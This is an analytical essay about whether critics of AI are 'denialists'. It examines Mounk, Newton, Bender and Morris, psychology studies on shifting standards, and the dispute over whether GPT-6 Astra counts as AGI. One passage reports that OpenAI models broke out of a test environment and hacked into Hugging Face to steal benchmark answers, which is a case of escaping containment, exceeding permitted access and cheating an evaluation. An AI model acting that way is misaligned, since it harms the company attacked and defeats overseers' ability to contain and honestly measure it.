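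Rosenberg offers evidence about AI but none about anybody's grief. Some of his evidence also fails to rebut the skeptics. He cites a McKinsey report that 20% of organisations already got tangible value from generative AI, but a skeptic could cite the same figure for the opposite view. And people who call AI a bubble needn't deny that it works, because investors can pay too much for shares in a technology that goes on to transform the economy. He is more convincing when he argues directly, and one of his objections deserves an answer whatever his opponents feel about machines. Some critics say that true creativity requires inner motivation, and he objects that this defines creativity by how people experience it and ignores how original or useful the work is.

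In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk describes three kinds of article that he counts as denial. Some call AI incompetent. Others call it a "stochastic parrot", a phrase from a 2021 paper for a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. The rest say its economic effects will be small. He dismisses attempts to play down the coming revolution as "little more than cope", meaning a comforting story people tell themselves.

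Mounk's best example is a New Yorker essay by Jia Tolentino, who called AI "frankly gross" and admitted that she had never used ChatGPT. Readers can fairly discount a verdict on a product from someone who hasn't tried it. But most of the passage he quotes is about harms such as loneliness and hidden bias, which a person can object to while believing that the product works well.

He responds to the parrot argument that a program that does weeks of skilled work in a moment will change the world, however it does it. This refutes the idea that such a program can't be useful, but leaves open whether it understands anything, which people who call it a parrot often mean to deny.

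Mounk concedes that the promised gains in productivity hadn't appeared. He explains that firms must reorganise before they can benefit from a new technology, and that in medicine strict rules and powerful professions hold back tools that already match the best doctors at some tasks. People who expect AI's effects to be slow give the same main reason, but Mounk thinks these barriers will give way fairly soon. That is a disagreement about timing, which is hard to describe as denial.

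In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a benchmark. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the journalist Casey Newton describes three responses he received on the social network Bluesky after posting about the models' behaviour. One person called the story a marketing pitch, another said the models had no intent beyond their prompt, and a third said they weren't sentient and had learned from hacker stories and science fiction. Newton, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, thought all these arguments "serve as invitations to stop thinking about AI".

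Only the first person disputes what happened, and the argument is bad because Hugging Face had to defend itself against the attack and law enforcement became involved. The other two accept that the break-in happened and argue about how to describe or explain it. Newton admits that the point about science fiction is more irrelevant than wrong. He is right that a company whose data was stolen won't much care whether the thief was sentient. But someone can deny that a model has intentions and still want tighter control of it, perhaps because they hold OpenAI responsible.

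Kagan-Kans (2026) makes a related charge in *The left is missing out on AI*, where he says the left has convinced itself that AI is something to hate, mock and ignore. A charge against a movement is even harder to test than one against a person, because the members who mock AI as useless may not be the ones who hate it for taking jobs.

People who campaign against dangerous AI have a practical reason to worry when others dismiss its abilities, because anyone who thinks chatbots are weak will find warnings of catastrophe silly. Dislike of AI may incline people to think it weak, but it doesn't have to. The campaigners themselves fear AI because they think it will be powerful.

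### Where the word comes from

The word "denialism" came into the argument about AI from disputes over public health and climate. *Denialism* (Diethelm and McKee, 2009) takes its definition from the brothers Mark and Chris Hoofnagle, a physiologist and a lawyer, who define it as using rhetoric to create the appearance of legitimate debate where there is none, in order to reject something scientists agree on. The paper's examples include the claim that HIV does not cause AIDS. When South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki accepted this claim, thousands of mothers with HIV went without drugs that would have protected their children.

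Diethelm and McKee list five marks of denialism, and say that denialists use some or all of them together:

- alleging a conspiracy to explain why scientists agree
- relying on fake experts, often while attacking real ones
- citing isolated papers that dissent, or only the weakest papers on the other side
- expecting research to deliver what it can't
- misrepresenting opponents and arguing fallaciously.

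The fourth comes closest to moving the goalposts. In the early 1990s the tobacco company Philip Morris promoted a new standard for studies of disease, under which an odds ratio of 2 or less would not count as strong evidence of a cause, even if many careful studies agreed on it. The odds ratio is the odds of an illness among people exposed to something divided by the odds among people who aren't. The standard would have discounted a large body of research, including work on passive smoking, and no epidemiological body would accept it.

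Some critics reject an AI system for making mistakes without asking how many the alternative makes, and Morris (2026) objects to this in *VET*. A program that misdiagnoses fewer patients than doctors do could help many people. But demanding very few errors can be reasonable, particularly when an agent works unattended and nobody will catch its mistakes.

The definition also requires a scientific consensus, and for many claims about AI there isn't one. AI systems have proved famous conjectures, and anyone who says they haven't is denying an established fact. But people still disagree about whether these systems understand mathematics and how quickly they will change the economy. So at most the first of Mounk's three kinds of article can count as denialism, and only if the claim was false of the models available when the writer made it.

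This matters because Diethelm and McKee advise against debating the science with denialists. They say that scientists should normally test an opponent's argument, but that this is pointless with people who reject the ground rules of evidence and logic. They recommend discussing the denialists' tactics instead. That may be the right way to deal with a tobacco company after decades of independent research, but if people did the same with an open question about AI, they would stop discussing the question they need to answer.

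The financial interests also differ. Tobacco companies paid people to cast doubt on research by scientists who mostly had nothing to sell, whereas the companies that sell AI products also do much of the research and announce many of the results. Newton compares the "marketing" reply with the claim that climate scientists are in it for the money, but people are sometimes right to distrust an AI company's announcement, as they were when OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced the Erdős solutions.

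### What the experiments measured

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin have come closest to testing the diagnosis. They began after noticing how people talked about AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Santoro recalled that "people often seemed defensive" and turned to what AI still couldn't do (Simmons 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). Psychologists have a theory that people define their own group by contrast with others. Santoro and Monin suspected that AI had become one of those other groups, and that people would change their idea of what makes us human to keep humans distinct from it.

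They published five studies in 2023, with 5,111 participants in all. They first listed 20 human attributes. Ten seemed to be shared by machines, such as using language, using logic and remembering things, and ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people supported the division. Respondents rated humans above AI on all 20 attributes, but by much more on the distinctive ones.

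In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article, half about advances in AI and half, as a control, about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. Santoro and Monin ran more experiments to address other explanations, such as that participants had guessed what the researchers wanted, or that thinking about any humanlike thing would have the same effect. Even a brief statement that AI was improving produced the result.

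They also predicted that people would say logic, language and the other shared attributes were less essential, but people didn't, and only put more weight on other attributes. This result doesn't fit Tesler's saying, which implies that an ability stops counting once a machine has it.

The experiments also don't show that people's ideas changed very much. With about 400 people in each group, a study will usually detect a difference as small as a fifth of a standard deviation. If the true difference were that small, a randomly chosen reader of the AI article would rate the distinctive attributes higher than a randomly chosen reader of the tree article about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the articles made no difference. Repeating the experiment makes it more certain that there is an effect, but not that the effect is large.

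Simmons describes the idea behind the research as "moving the goalposts", but none of the participants had agreed on a test for machines or rejected a machine's result. They may also have taken "essential to being human" to mean "what sets people apart". If so, news that machines can use language gave them a sensible reason to look elsewhere for the difference.

Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar. Monin told Simmons that the effect was probably growing as news of AI spread. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, he and Santoro raised the opposite possibility, that people who use such tools every day no longer feel threatened by them.

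*Moving the Goal Posts*, a preprint about art rather than human nature, combines an observational study with a preregistered experiment. The observational study covered discussions in Reddit art forums and critics' reviews on the website Artnet. After ChatGPT's release, forum users and critics put more weight on criteria that don't apply to AI, relative to criteria that do. In the online experiment, some participants rated an AI-made sculpture and then a human-made one, while others rated only human-made sculptures. When judging the human-made sculpture, those who had already rated the AI-made one gave more importance to criteria that apply less well to AI.

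The experiment is the better evidence, because a comparison of reviews before and after November 2022 can't easily separate the effects of ChatGPT, which at first produced only text, from those of the image generators that had appeared earlier that year. But even the experiment concerns the standards people apply to human artists. That makes simple evasion a less likely explanation, since someone who only wanted to dismiss a machine's sculpture would have no need to judge a human's differently. Seeing good work from a machine may have made participants notice that they had always cared about the artist's life or intentions, or they may have come to care about such things because a machine lacks them, and their ratings would look the same in both cases.

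*Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports that people rated art as less creative when they thought AI had made it, and that the difference was larger among those who believed that only humans can be creative. Millet and colleagues interpret this as people defending a worldview that AI threatens. The raters could also just be applying their beliefs consistently. Someone who thinks creativity is human by definition will give a machine's picture a lower rating even if they don't feel threatened by it, though they would still need to justify the definition.

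The denial charge depends on experts changing their standard of evidence for a capability after a machine meets it, and none of these studies measured that. Their participants were mainly members of the public, who rated human attributes or works of art. Researchers could test the charge more directly by describing a reasoning test to a group of AI experts, telling half of them that a model had passed and half that it had failed, and asking everyone how well the test measures reasoning. If skeptics told of a pass rated the test lower than skeptics told of a failure, they would be judging it by its result. Enthusiasts told of a failure might do the same. Even then, the experiment would only show a tendency in a group, and a particular skeptic's objection to the test could still be correct.

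### Replies to the charge

Emily Bender answered Rosenberg in January 2026 with *Resistance Isn't Denialism*. She complains that he argues with "pundits" and "influencers" without naming or citing them, and points out that he is the chief executive of an AI company. In her view, the label of denial lets people dismiss opponents as frightened, ignorant or given to wishful thinking, when they are "actively fighting". She wants to discuss the harm done by the industry, including the theft of artists' work, the devaluing of labour and the building of enormous data centres. Arguments about those harms don't depend on AI being weak, so a list of its achievements doesn't answer them.

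Bender's reply is less satisfactory about what AI can do. The business professor Ethan Mollick had said on a podcast that critics should try as hard as they can to make AI work before walking away from it. Bender answered, "No, thank you." She said it wasn't her job to set up test cases that companies could use to prove how useful their systems are. She's right, and nobody has to do unpaid testing to criticise an industry. But Bender has also published claims about what language models can't do, including that a model trained only on text couldn't add three and five. Anyone who makes such a claim owes readers an account of what would refute it, even if companies would profit from the answer.

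Bender also rejects the term AI. Bender (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that people apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech, match faces and generate text, and she thinks grouping them together is part of the marketing. She has a point, since success at predicting proteins is little evidence of whether a chatbot gives good legal advice. But if the term is too loose for "AI can do this" to mean anything, then "AI can't do this" is meaningless too. Newton complained in Platformer that denialists are "obsessed with the definitions of terms", which is fair when a dispute over the word replaces discussion of what the model did.

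Another reply came from Richard Stevens, a lawyer and fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design. In *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, published by Mind Matters, he notices that Rosenberg shifts from denialism, the rejection of established facts, to denial, an ordinary response to bad news. This treats critics who have rejected no established fact as if they had a psychological problem. Stevens calls this poisoning the well, or discrediting people in advance so that nobody considers what they say. He accepts that some claims would deserve the denialist label, such as "AI systems never improve".

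Rosenberg's essay names no denier, but that complaint doesn't apply to all of these essays. Mounk named Tolentino, and Newton quoted his critics by username. Naming people helps because readers can look up what they wrote and may find that they denied less than the label suggests.

Skeptics can just as easily allege motives on the other side. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites several papers that question the motives and incentives behind claims about AGI. Morris observes that the most optimistic predictions often come from the heads of AI companies and the investors who fund them. Among skeptics, Mind Matters asks its readers for donations to support content about "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", so it would lose by admitting that machines can think. Other skeptics sell books and newsletters. Nearly everyone in this debate has a possible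 motive, and having one doesn't make an argument wrong.

Motives matter when we have to take someone's word for something. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would announce a breakthrough 95% of the time if it were real and 40% of the time if it weren't. Its announcement then multiplies the odds that the breakthrough is real by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. If an observer with nothing to gain would also announce a real breakthrough 95% of the time but a false one only 5% of the time, their word multiplies the odds by 19. This difference disappears once other people have checked the result themselves, as they have with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, from which Anthropic had a great deal to gain.

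### From "AI can't" to "its effects will be slow"

Many skeptics now grant that AI can do remarkable things but say it will change society slowly. Mounk treats this position as the last stage of denial, and it can look like a retreat to someone who remembers earlier arguments that language models are only parrots.

Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, offers a way to separate the claims. VET stands for valence, effectiveness and trajectory. Valence is whether a person thinks AI is good or bad, and effectiveness is how well they think it works. Trajectory is how fast they expect things to change, and Morris divides it into technical progress, adoption and impact. She uses these dimensions to describe four common positions in American debate:

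| Position | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow |

Morris criticises all four and, unlike Rosenberg, gives names. She puts Bender, the sociologist Alex Hanna and Gary Marcus under Denial, but notes that Bender and Hanna object to the idea that any computer could be intelligent, whereas Marcus thinks the current method will fail and recommends another. A new language model could therefore count as evidence against Marcus's view without answering Bender and Hanna's main objection.

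She also thinks that people in the Denial camp seem to contradict themselves when they say that AI doesn't work yet warn that companies will adopt it too quickly. But the two claims are compatible in her own framework. An employer can replace good workers with bad software because it is cheap or because the sales pitch was persuasive. Effectiveness is then low and adoption fast, which is a good reason to view the result negatively.

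Morris's main example of Normalcy is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which they also count as normal technologies, and said that calling AI normal "is not to understate its impact". They argued that in many fields people adopt AI decades after it is invented. They made this argument three months before AI reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad and well over a year before it solved Navier–Stokes, so they can't have devised it to explain those results away.

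Nor does the claim depend on any limit to what AI can do. Morris mentions Amdahl's law, a formula from computing that also applies to other work. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of a process by a factor of *s*, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Suppose a new drug takes ten years, three to find a promising compound and seven for trials and approval. If AI finds the compound 100 times faster (*f* = 0.3, *s* = 100), the drug still takes just over seven years. An infinitely fast AI would save only about eleven more days. A skeptic can therefore accept every AI result in mathematics and still expect new medicines to arrive slowly. The skeptic would be wrong if regulators found a safe way to shorten the trials, or if AI could predict a drug's effects well enough to replace some of them.

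Narayanan and Kapoor have since joined Rishi Bommasani in founding a research organisation to study such bottlenecks. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) charts opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. Many heads of AI companies score high on the first and low on the second, because they expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. The three founders take both seriously. They expect the pace of transformation to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI, and they want serious reforms to institutions.

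The core position has not changed since 2025, though the tone may have. Morris took the earlier essay to imply that nobody needs to take drastic action, while the new one says that adapting to advanced AI "will require dramatic institutional change". Either she read too much complacency into the first essay or its writers have become more worried, which would be reasonable given the evidence from 2026.

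For other people, the move may be a retreat. Someone who said in 2023 that language models would never reason, and who now says only that their effects will be slow, has replaced a claim about effectiveness with one about adoption. That is legitimate if they admit that the first claim failed. Narayanan and Kapoor held the second claim all along, but other people can't use that as a defence.

The philosopher Dan Williams describes a "responsible AI scepticism" that accepts that AI is improving fast. It rules out calling models stochastic parrots or fancy autocomplete, or confidently predicting that progress from the methods behind them is about to stall. A responsible sceptic may still doubt that AI will soon automate its own development, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that society will be transformed soon afterwards. Williams counts as responsible sceptics Narayanan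 and Steven Pinker, whose own record of predictions is mixed.

One reason Williams gives for doubt is that extraordinary events are rare, so a forecast of the fastest transformation in history needs unusually strong evidence. But he thinks no skeptical argument is conclusive, and that the best ones show at most that the change enthusiasts expect will be slower and more uneven than they think. He concludes that responsible skeptics must take seriously the possibility that the people they call crazy are right.

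His test for responsibility rules out claiming that AI can't do things that it can already do or "is clearly on track to be able to do". The first part is easy to apply, but the second is weaker because people disagree about what AI is on track to do. A skeptic who doubted in early 2025 that a language model would soon win an olympiad gold medal was making a legitimate forecast, and it would be unfair to call it irresponsible just because it turned out wrong.

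In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens writes that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which argues that AI's effects will be slow, is still popular "primarily because people would like it to be true", and admits to wanting this too. That wish might explain why people share the essay, but it can't show that the essay is wrong, and oliviahelens also argues against its claims directly.

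Evidence about adoption would be more useful, and so far it is mixed. Morris argues that AI's mathematical discoveries and its success at finding security flaws suggest a faster impact than Normalcy allows, but those are mainly signs of technical progress. Her evidence about programming is more relevant. The AI industry has widely adopted coding agents, some software companies have laid off staff because of them, and hiring for junior programming jobs has slowed. By contrast, regulation and public distrust have kept self-driving cars to a few cities, although Morris reports that they have a better safety record than human drivers. Anyone who expects slow effects should therefore say which industries they mean, and by what date they would expect to see a change if they were wrong.

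## Shifting standards among enthusiasts and the dispute over AGI

Enthusiasts can shift a standard as easily as skeptics, though usually in the other direction. They may accept evidence that falls short of an agreed criterion, as Scott Alexander did when he counted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. Enthusiasts may also explain away every failure, which is harder to detect because each explanation could be true.

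### Four excuses for a failure

A blogger complains in *The Scotsman AI Fallacy* that whenever someone reports a failure, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, the replies blame the user for writing a poor prompt. He suggests asking why, in that case, the company sold the product as "intuitive".

The prompt is sometimes to blame for a model's failure. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt brought language models up to the human level on nested sentences. But anyone who tries enough prompts will eventually succeed by luck. If each of 20 prompts has an independent 10% chance of producing the right answer by accident, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. Whoever blames the prompt should therefore write a better one and let someone else run it, unchanged, on new tasks of the same kind. If it works, the model had the ability. The blogger could still be right about the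 product, because people who buy a tool meant for everyone will have to write their own prompts.

The excuse "You used last spring's model" is easier to check, since anyone with access can run the same task, and new ones like it, on the current model. In 2026, using a newer model often changed the result, most dramatically on ARC-AGI-3. But newer models aren't always better. One version of GPT-3 miscounted frogs that an earlier version had counted correctly. The excuse also doesn't justify old advice. If an enthusiast told a law firm last spring that the model was ready to draft its briefs, an invented case in one of those briefs counts against the advice, even if this autumn's model invents none.

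"The next version will fix it" is a forecast, so anyone who says it needs to name the failure and a deadline. Alexander made a fair forecast in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, where he expected "certain particular minor problems" with the image generator DALL-E to disappear with the next update. He turned down Gary Marcus's bet that GPT-4 would still make lots of mistakes, because he agreed. Someone who names neither the problem nor the version can repeat the promise after every release, much as Elon Musk did with self-driving cars. Even a correct forecast doesn't answer complaints about the current version.

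The last excuse, "people make that mistake too", is a good answer to a skeptic who treats the mistake as proof that a system can't reason, as long as people do make it. To find out, researchers have to give people and models the same test under comparable conditions, as Ying and colleagues did with questions of social judgment. But a model can make mistakes as rarely as people do and still be a riskier replacement for them. Suppose a person and a model each miss a certain flaw in 1% of contracts. Three people whose mistakes are independent will all miss it in about one contract in a million, while three copies of a model that always fail on the same contracts will all miss it in one in a hundred. Anyone who uses the excuse to defend replacing people should first check whether copies of the model make the same mistakes.

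### What people have meant by AGI

Anyone who claims that AGI has arrived can choose from many definitions, often without saying which one they have in mind. In the 1990s, when interest in AI had slumped, a small group of researchers still hoped to build thinking machines. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, writes that AGI became their banner, and that the meaning of the term has since slipped. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares several recent definitions and concludes that they measure different things. This table adds OpenAI's own definitions and what they imply about GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI released in September 2026:

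| Date | Who used it | What AGI means | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Early AGI researchers | Broad ability, in contrast to programs that do one task | Yes, on a loose reading |
| 2018 | OpenAI's charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Nobody has shown that it does |
| 2019 onwards | François Chollet and ARC Prize | Being able to learn whatever people can learn, and just as efficiently | ARC-AGI-3 tests only part of this |
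| 2023 | OpenAI | "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" | Depends on which humans and which tasks |
| 2023 | Google DeepMind | A scale of levels, on which "Competent AGI" comes closest to most earlier ideas of AGI | The 2023 paper put leading models one level lower, at "Emerging" |
| Reported in 2024 | OpenAI and Microsoft | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Nobody has shown that it does |
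| 2025 | A group of 33 researchers | The cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult | Earlier models fell short, especially in long-term memory |

The Information reported the profit threshold in December 2024, in an article on the agreement between the two companies. The threshold is easier to check than most of the others, but it measures intelligence badly, because a company might make a large profit from a mediocre system if it had a monopoly and would make none from a brilliant system it gave away.

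OpenAI's other definitions have problems too. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects that the charter's definition depends on what societies choose to pay for. She also asks which humans an AI system would have to be "generally smarter" than, at what, and with which tools. Hanna and Bender argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of those trying to build AGI. As another sign of vagueness, they cite Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, saying he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition".

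Small differences in wording can greatly change experts' forecasts. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys that asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which sounds nearly the same, the experts didn't reach even odds until 2116. Two people who disagree by decades about when AGI will come may therefore just have different definitions in mind.

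### Brockman's claim and Marcus's answer

At a briefing on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, imagined people looking back in a few years and asking when AGI was created. "I think it might be about this model," he said of GPT-6 Astra. He ended with the line Axios quoted in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that he left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified, but added "I think we're there". A few days later Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

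AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman admired Turing for replacing an undefined question about intelligence with a test, and agreed with the interviewer that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled.

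Journalists supplied the missing definition of AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, explained the claim by quoting OpenAI's charter, which could easily lead readers to believe that Astra outperforms people at most paid work. That is a much stronger claim than Brockman's personal feeling that "we're there".

The published results don't support the stronger claim, that Astra meets the charter's definition of AGI. Brockman stressed Astra's skill at operating a computer, and on OSWorld 2.0, which tests that skill, it scored 72.6%. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 65.7% and taken nearly twice as long per task. But EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement gave no score for GDPval, a test of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Astra also scored only about 21% on the freelance projects of the Remote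 Labor Index. If Brockman meant a weaker definition than the charter's, he should have said so and conceded that nobody had shown Astra to meet the charter's.

OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft had attached contractual consequences to AGI, so a formal declaration would once have been a serious step. Asked whether he was making one, Brockman replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler concluded that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term and had nothing to lose by making the claim. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". The two may disagree without either having changed his mind, but they run the same company, and its charter still defines the term.

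Marcus (2026) replied the same day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, writing that Astra looked "pretty impressive" and that several reports suggested "a genuine advance". This was a notable concession, since nine months earlier he had argued that language models weren't delivering the promised revolution and probably never would (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). But he denied that success on ARC-AGI, despite the benchmark's name, proved that Astra was AGI. He expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks and better results where a computer can check the answer. He called the robustness of Astra's new abilities "THE key question" and his own verdict very tentative.

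Marcus also felt vindicated. For nearly a decade he had urged developers to give AI symbolic world models, or explicit records of what exists in a situation and how it behaves. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote compact notes like this as it played, recording things such as where objects were and what each control did. Whether this supports Marcus depends on how Astra came to do it. If OpenAI's developers added a separate symbolic component, they followed something like his advice. If a language model learned to write the notes through ordinary training, he was right that such models help but wrong to think that the usual methods couldn't produce them. Marcus himself complained that outsiders knew little about how the system works, so it was too early for him to claim vindication.

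His challenge was to see whether Astra could make progress on any of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. As far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at even one. He and Brundage had said that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. He had published the list 20 months earlier, so he can't have written it to exclude Astra.

Marcus's list is less useful when a system fails. In gleem's Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, one participant objected that Marcus had set the bar high and that nobody uses these tasks to measure human intelligence. Completing eight of them requires producing a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery, so almost everyone would fail, even though almost everyone has general intelligence. Marcus should accept eight completed tasks as strong evidence that Astra has general intelligence, but if it completes only five, it might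 still be more capable than most of us.

### The case that AGI has arrived

Some researchers think AGI arrived several years earlier than Brockman does. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University declared in a 2023 essay that it was already here. As Musser explains, Agüera y Arcas separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general, though barely articulate. They could do things nobody had directly trained them to do, because predicting the next word of any text requires grammar and much knowledge about the world. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he says. He thinks many people who now say AGI either mean superintelligence or are asking whether a machine is conscious.

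Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks also argued in Nature in 2026 that AI already has general intelligence, partly on the ground that no individual person can do everything. This is reasonable, since no human could match the best physicist, novelist and surgeon at once.

On this argument, the skeptics have changed the standard. If AGI originally meant the opposite of a program that only filters spam, people who now demand superhuman skill or a creative spark have raised the standard. Agüera y Arcas can also say that he has used the same criterion since 2023, before any of this year's results. OpenAI can't use this defence, because its charter has set a much more demanding standard since 2018. His view also conflicts with Brockman's, since AGI can't have arrived with a language model released in September 2026 if it had already arrived with the first language models.

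One objection is that people with brain damage can lose the ability to understand or produce words and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. If language and reasoning are separate in people, a machine could have language without reasoning. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models are different because their linguistic and reasoning abilities aren't cleanly separated, so there is no fixed limit to what people can ask of a model.

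Whether a model counts as generally intelligent depends on how often its replies are good and over how wide a range of subjects, not just on whether people can ask it anything. People could type anything to ELIZA in the 1960s, and it would reply. Agüera y Arcas's argument therefore needs a minimum level of skill as well as generality, and people can disagree about where to set it. The early models were far ahead of ELIZA, but many people would have set the minimum higher than "barely articulate".

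Two pioneers of AGI research reject his conclusion for other reasons. Joscha Bach thinks that a truly intelligent system wouldn't have to read the entire internet or use so much computing power on the simplest question. He expects it to be more compact than we are and to learn better from less. This is close to Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skills, and researchers could test for that efficiency by limiting what a system reads before they examine it. Ben Goertzel tried Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. His first complaint is a strange argument against AGI, since a machine that can do whatever an accomplished scientist asks of it, and do it faster, sounds very much like AGI. The second would be stronger if he said what a system with the spark would produce.

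### A term that worked better from a distance

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, thinks the term "AGI" has outlived its usefulness. *Summits and Goalposts* quotes a passage saying that, around 2006, the term let people refer loosely to systems far more capable than the spam filters and fraud detectors of the time. Today's best systems are inside what Toner calls the "fuzzy conceptual cloud" of AGI, because they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. A vague term is good enough for describing a distant goal, but people need a more precise one as they get close to it.

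Her argument explains why Agüera y Arcas and Marcus can look at the same model and disagree about whether AGI is here. It's also good advice for forecasters, since "AI will do most freelance programming by 2029" is easier to check than "AGI will arrive by 2029". But people can't simply drop the term "AGI", because companies and governments have written it into charters, contracts and policies, where someone still has to decide what it means.

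Aguilera Briones addresses that problem with the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are essentially contested. Competent speakers disagree endlessly about them because calling something art or a democracy praises it as well as describing it. If two critics argue over whether a pile of bricks is art, another photograph of the bricks won't settle the argument. Aguilera Briones claims only that AGI partly fits Gallie's description. It is a term of praise, it has many components, and its meaning can change with new cases. But Gallie also required the rival parties to recognise a shared example, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether they do. Aguilera Briones's account predicts that better AI systems won't end the dispute by themselves.

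Events since September fit that prediction, but ordinary vagueness would have led us to expect them too. The dispute is partly about the word "AGI", but also about what Astra can do. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra didn't fail at some "trivial things" that eight-year-olds manage. Evidence could settle that claim under any definition of AGI.

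The proposed remedy is to agree on a definition of AGI before weighing the evidence. Aguilera Briones tried this with evidence published in 2024 and 2025, testing the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only when AGI was defined by performance on tasks. It failed when AGI was defined by a scale of capabilities, a psychological profile or efficiency at learning new skills. The result was inconclusive under the economic definition, because there wasn't enough evidence that AI was replacing labour. People who reject the idea of a threshold wouldn't give a verdict either.

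Whoever chooses the definition can therefore choose the answer. To guard against this, Aguilera Briones would record who wrote each definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may change it. A company can write a good definition of something it hopes to sell, just as a carmaker can write a good safety standard, but outsiders should check it. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and says other people still need to test the method. It is also hard to ask for agreement about a concept that is supposed to divide people endlessly, but the two sides don't need a permanent agreement. People with different preferences could both accept the statement "Astra is AGI by this definition and hasn't been shown to be by that one".

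This discipline applies to denials as well. Johnson told Information Age that she doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no definition stable enough to judge it by. But the lack of such a definition is an equally good reason not to rule it out.

### The same checks and different burdens

The six checks for a changed criterion apply equally to skeptics and enthusiasts. Marcus does fairly well on them. He published his tasks in advance, conceded that Astra was an advance, and named a result that he would count as strong evidence. Brockman does worse, because his company had published a criterion and he claimed success without saying whether he still accepted it. He also did not name a result that would have made him wait for a later model before claiming success.

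Both sides also need to keep track of which system did what. Skeptics sometimes cite the failures of old models as if the newest ones shared them. Enthusiasts can make a similar mistake by crediting one system with the successes of several. The AGI Society gives an example from the week of Brockman's claim. A more capable internal model found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra translated it into code and checked it. The proof is excellent evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found it.

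The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. One correct AI proof of a hard theorem refutes the claim that AI can't prove hard theorems, but an enthusiast who says that a system is reliable needs far more than one success.

The claim that AGI has arrived, in the charter's sense, is even harder to establish because it covers most of the economy. A fair test would draw tasks at random, in proportion to what employers spend on them, and have judges compare AI's work with a person's without knowing which is which. If the two were equally good and there were no ties, AI would win 60 or more of 100 comparisons only about 3% of the time, so a score that high would be good evidence that AI was better. Famous successes don't show this, because they weren't chosen at random.

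Critics who claim that Astra falls short of AGI need evidence, and the Remote Labor Index provides some, but those who say only that nobody has shown it to be AGI don't have to run an experiment. Walsh's claim is the easiest to prove, because he needs only one task that eight-year-olds can do and Astra can't, though he would have to test the children as well.
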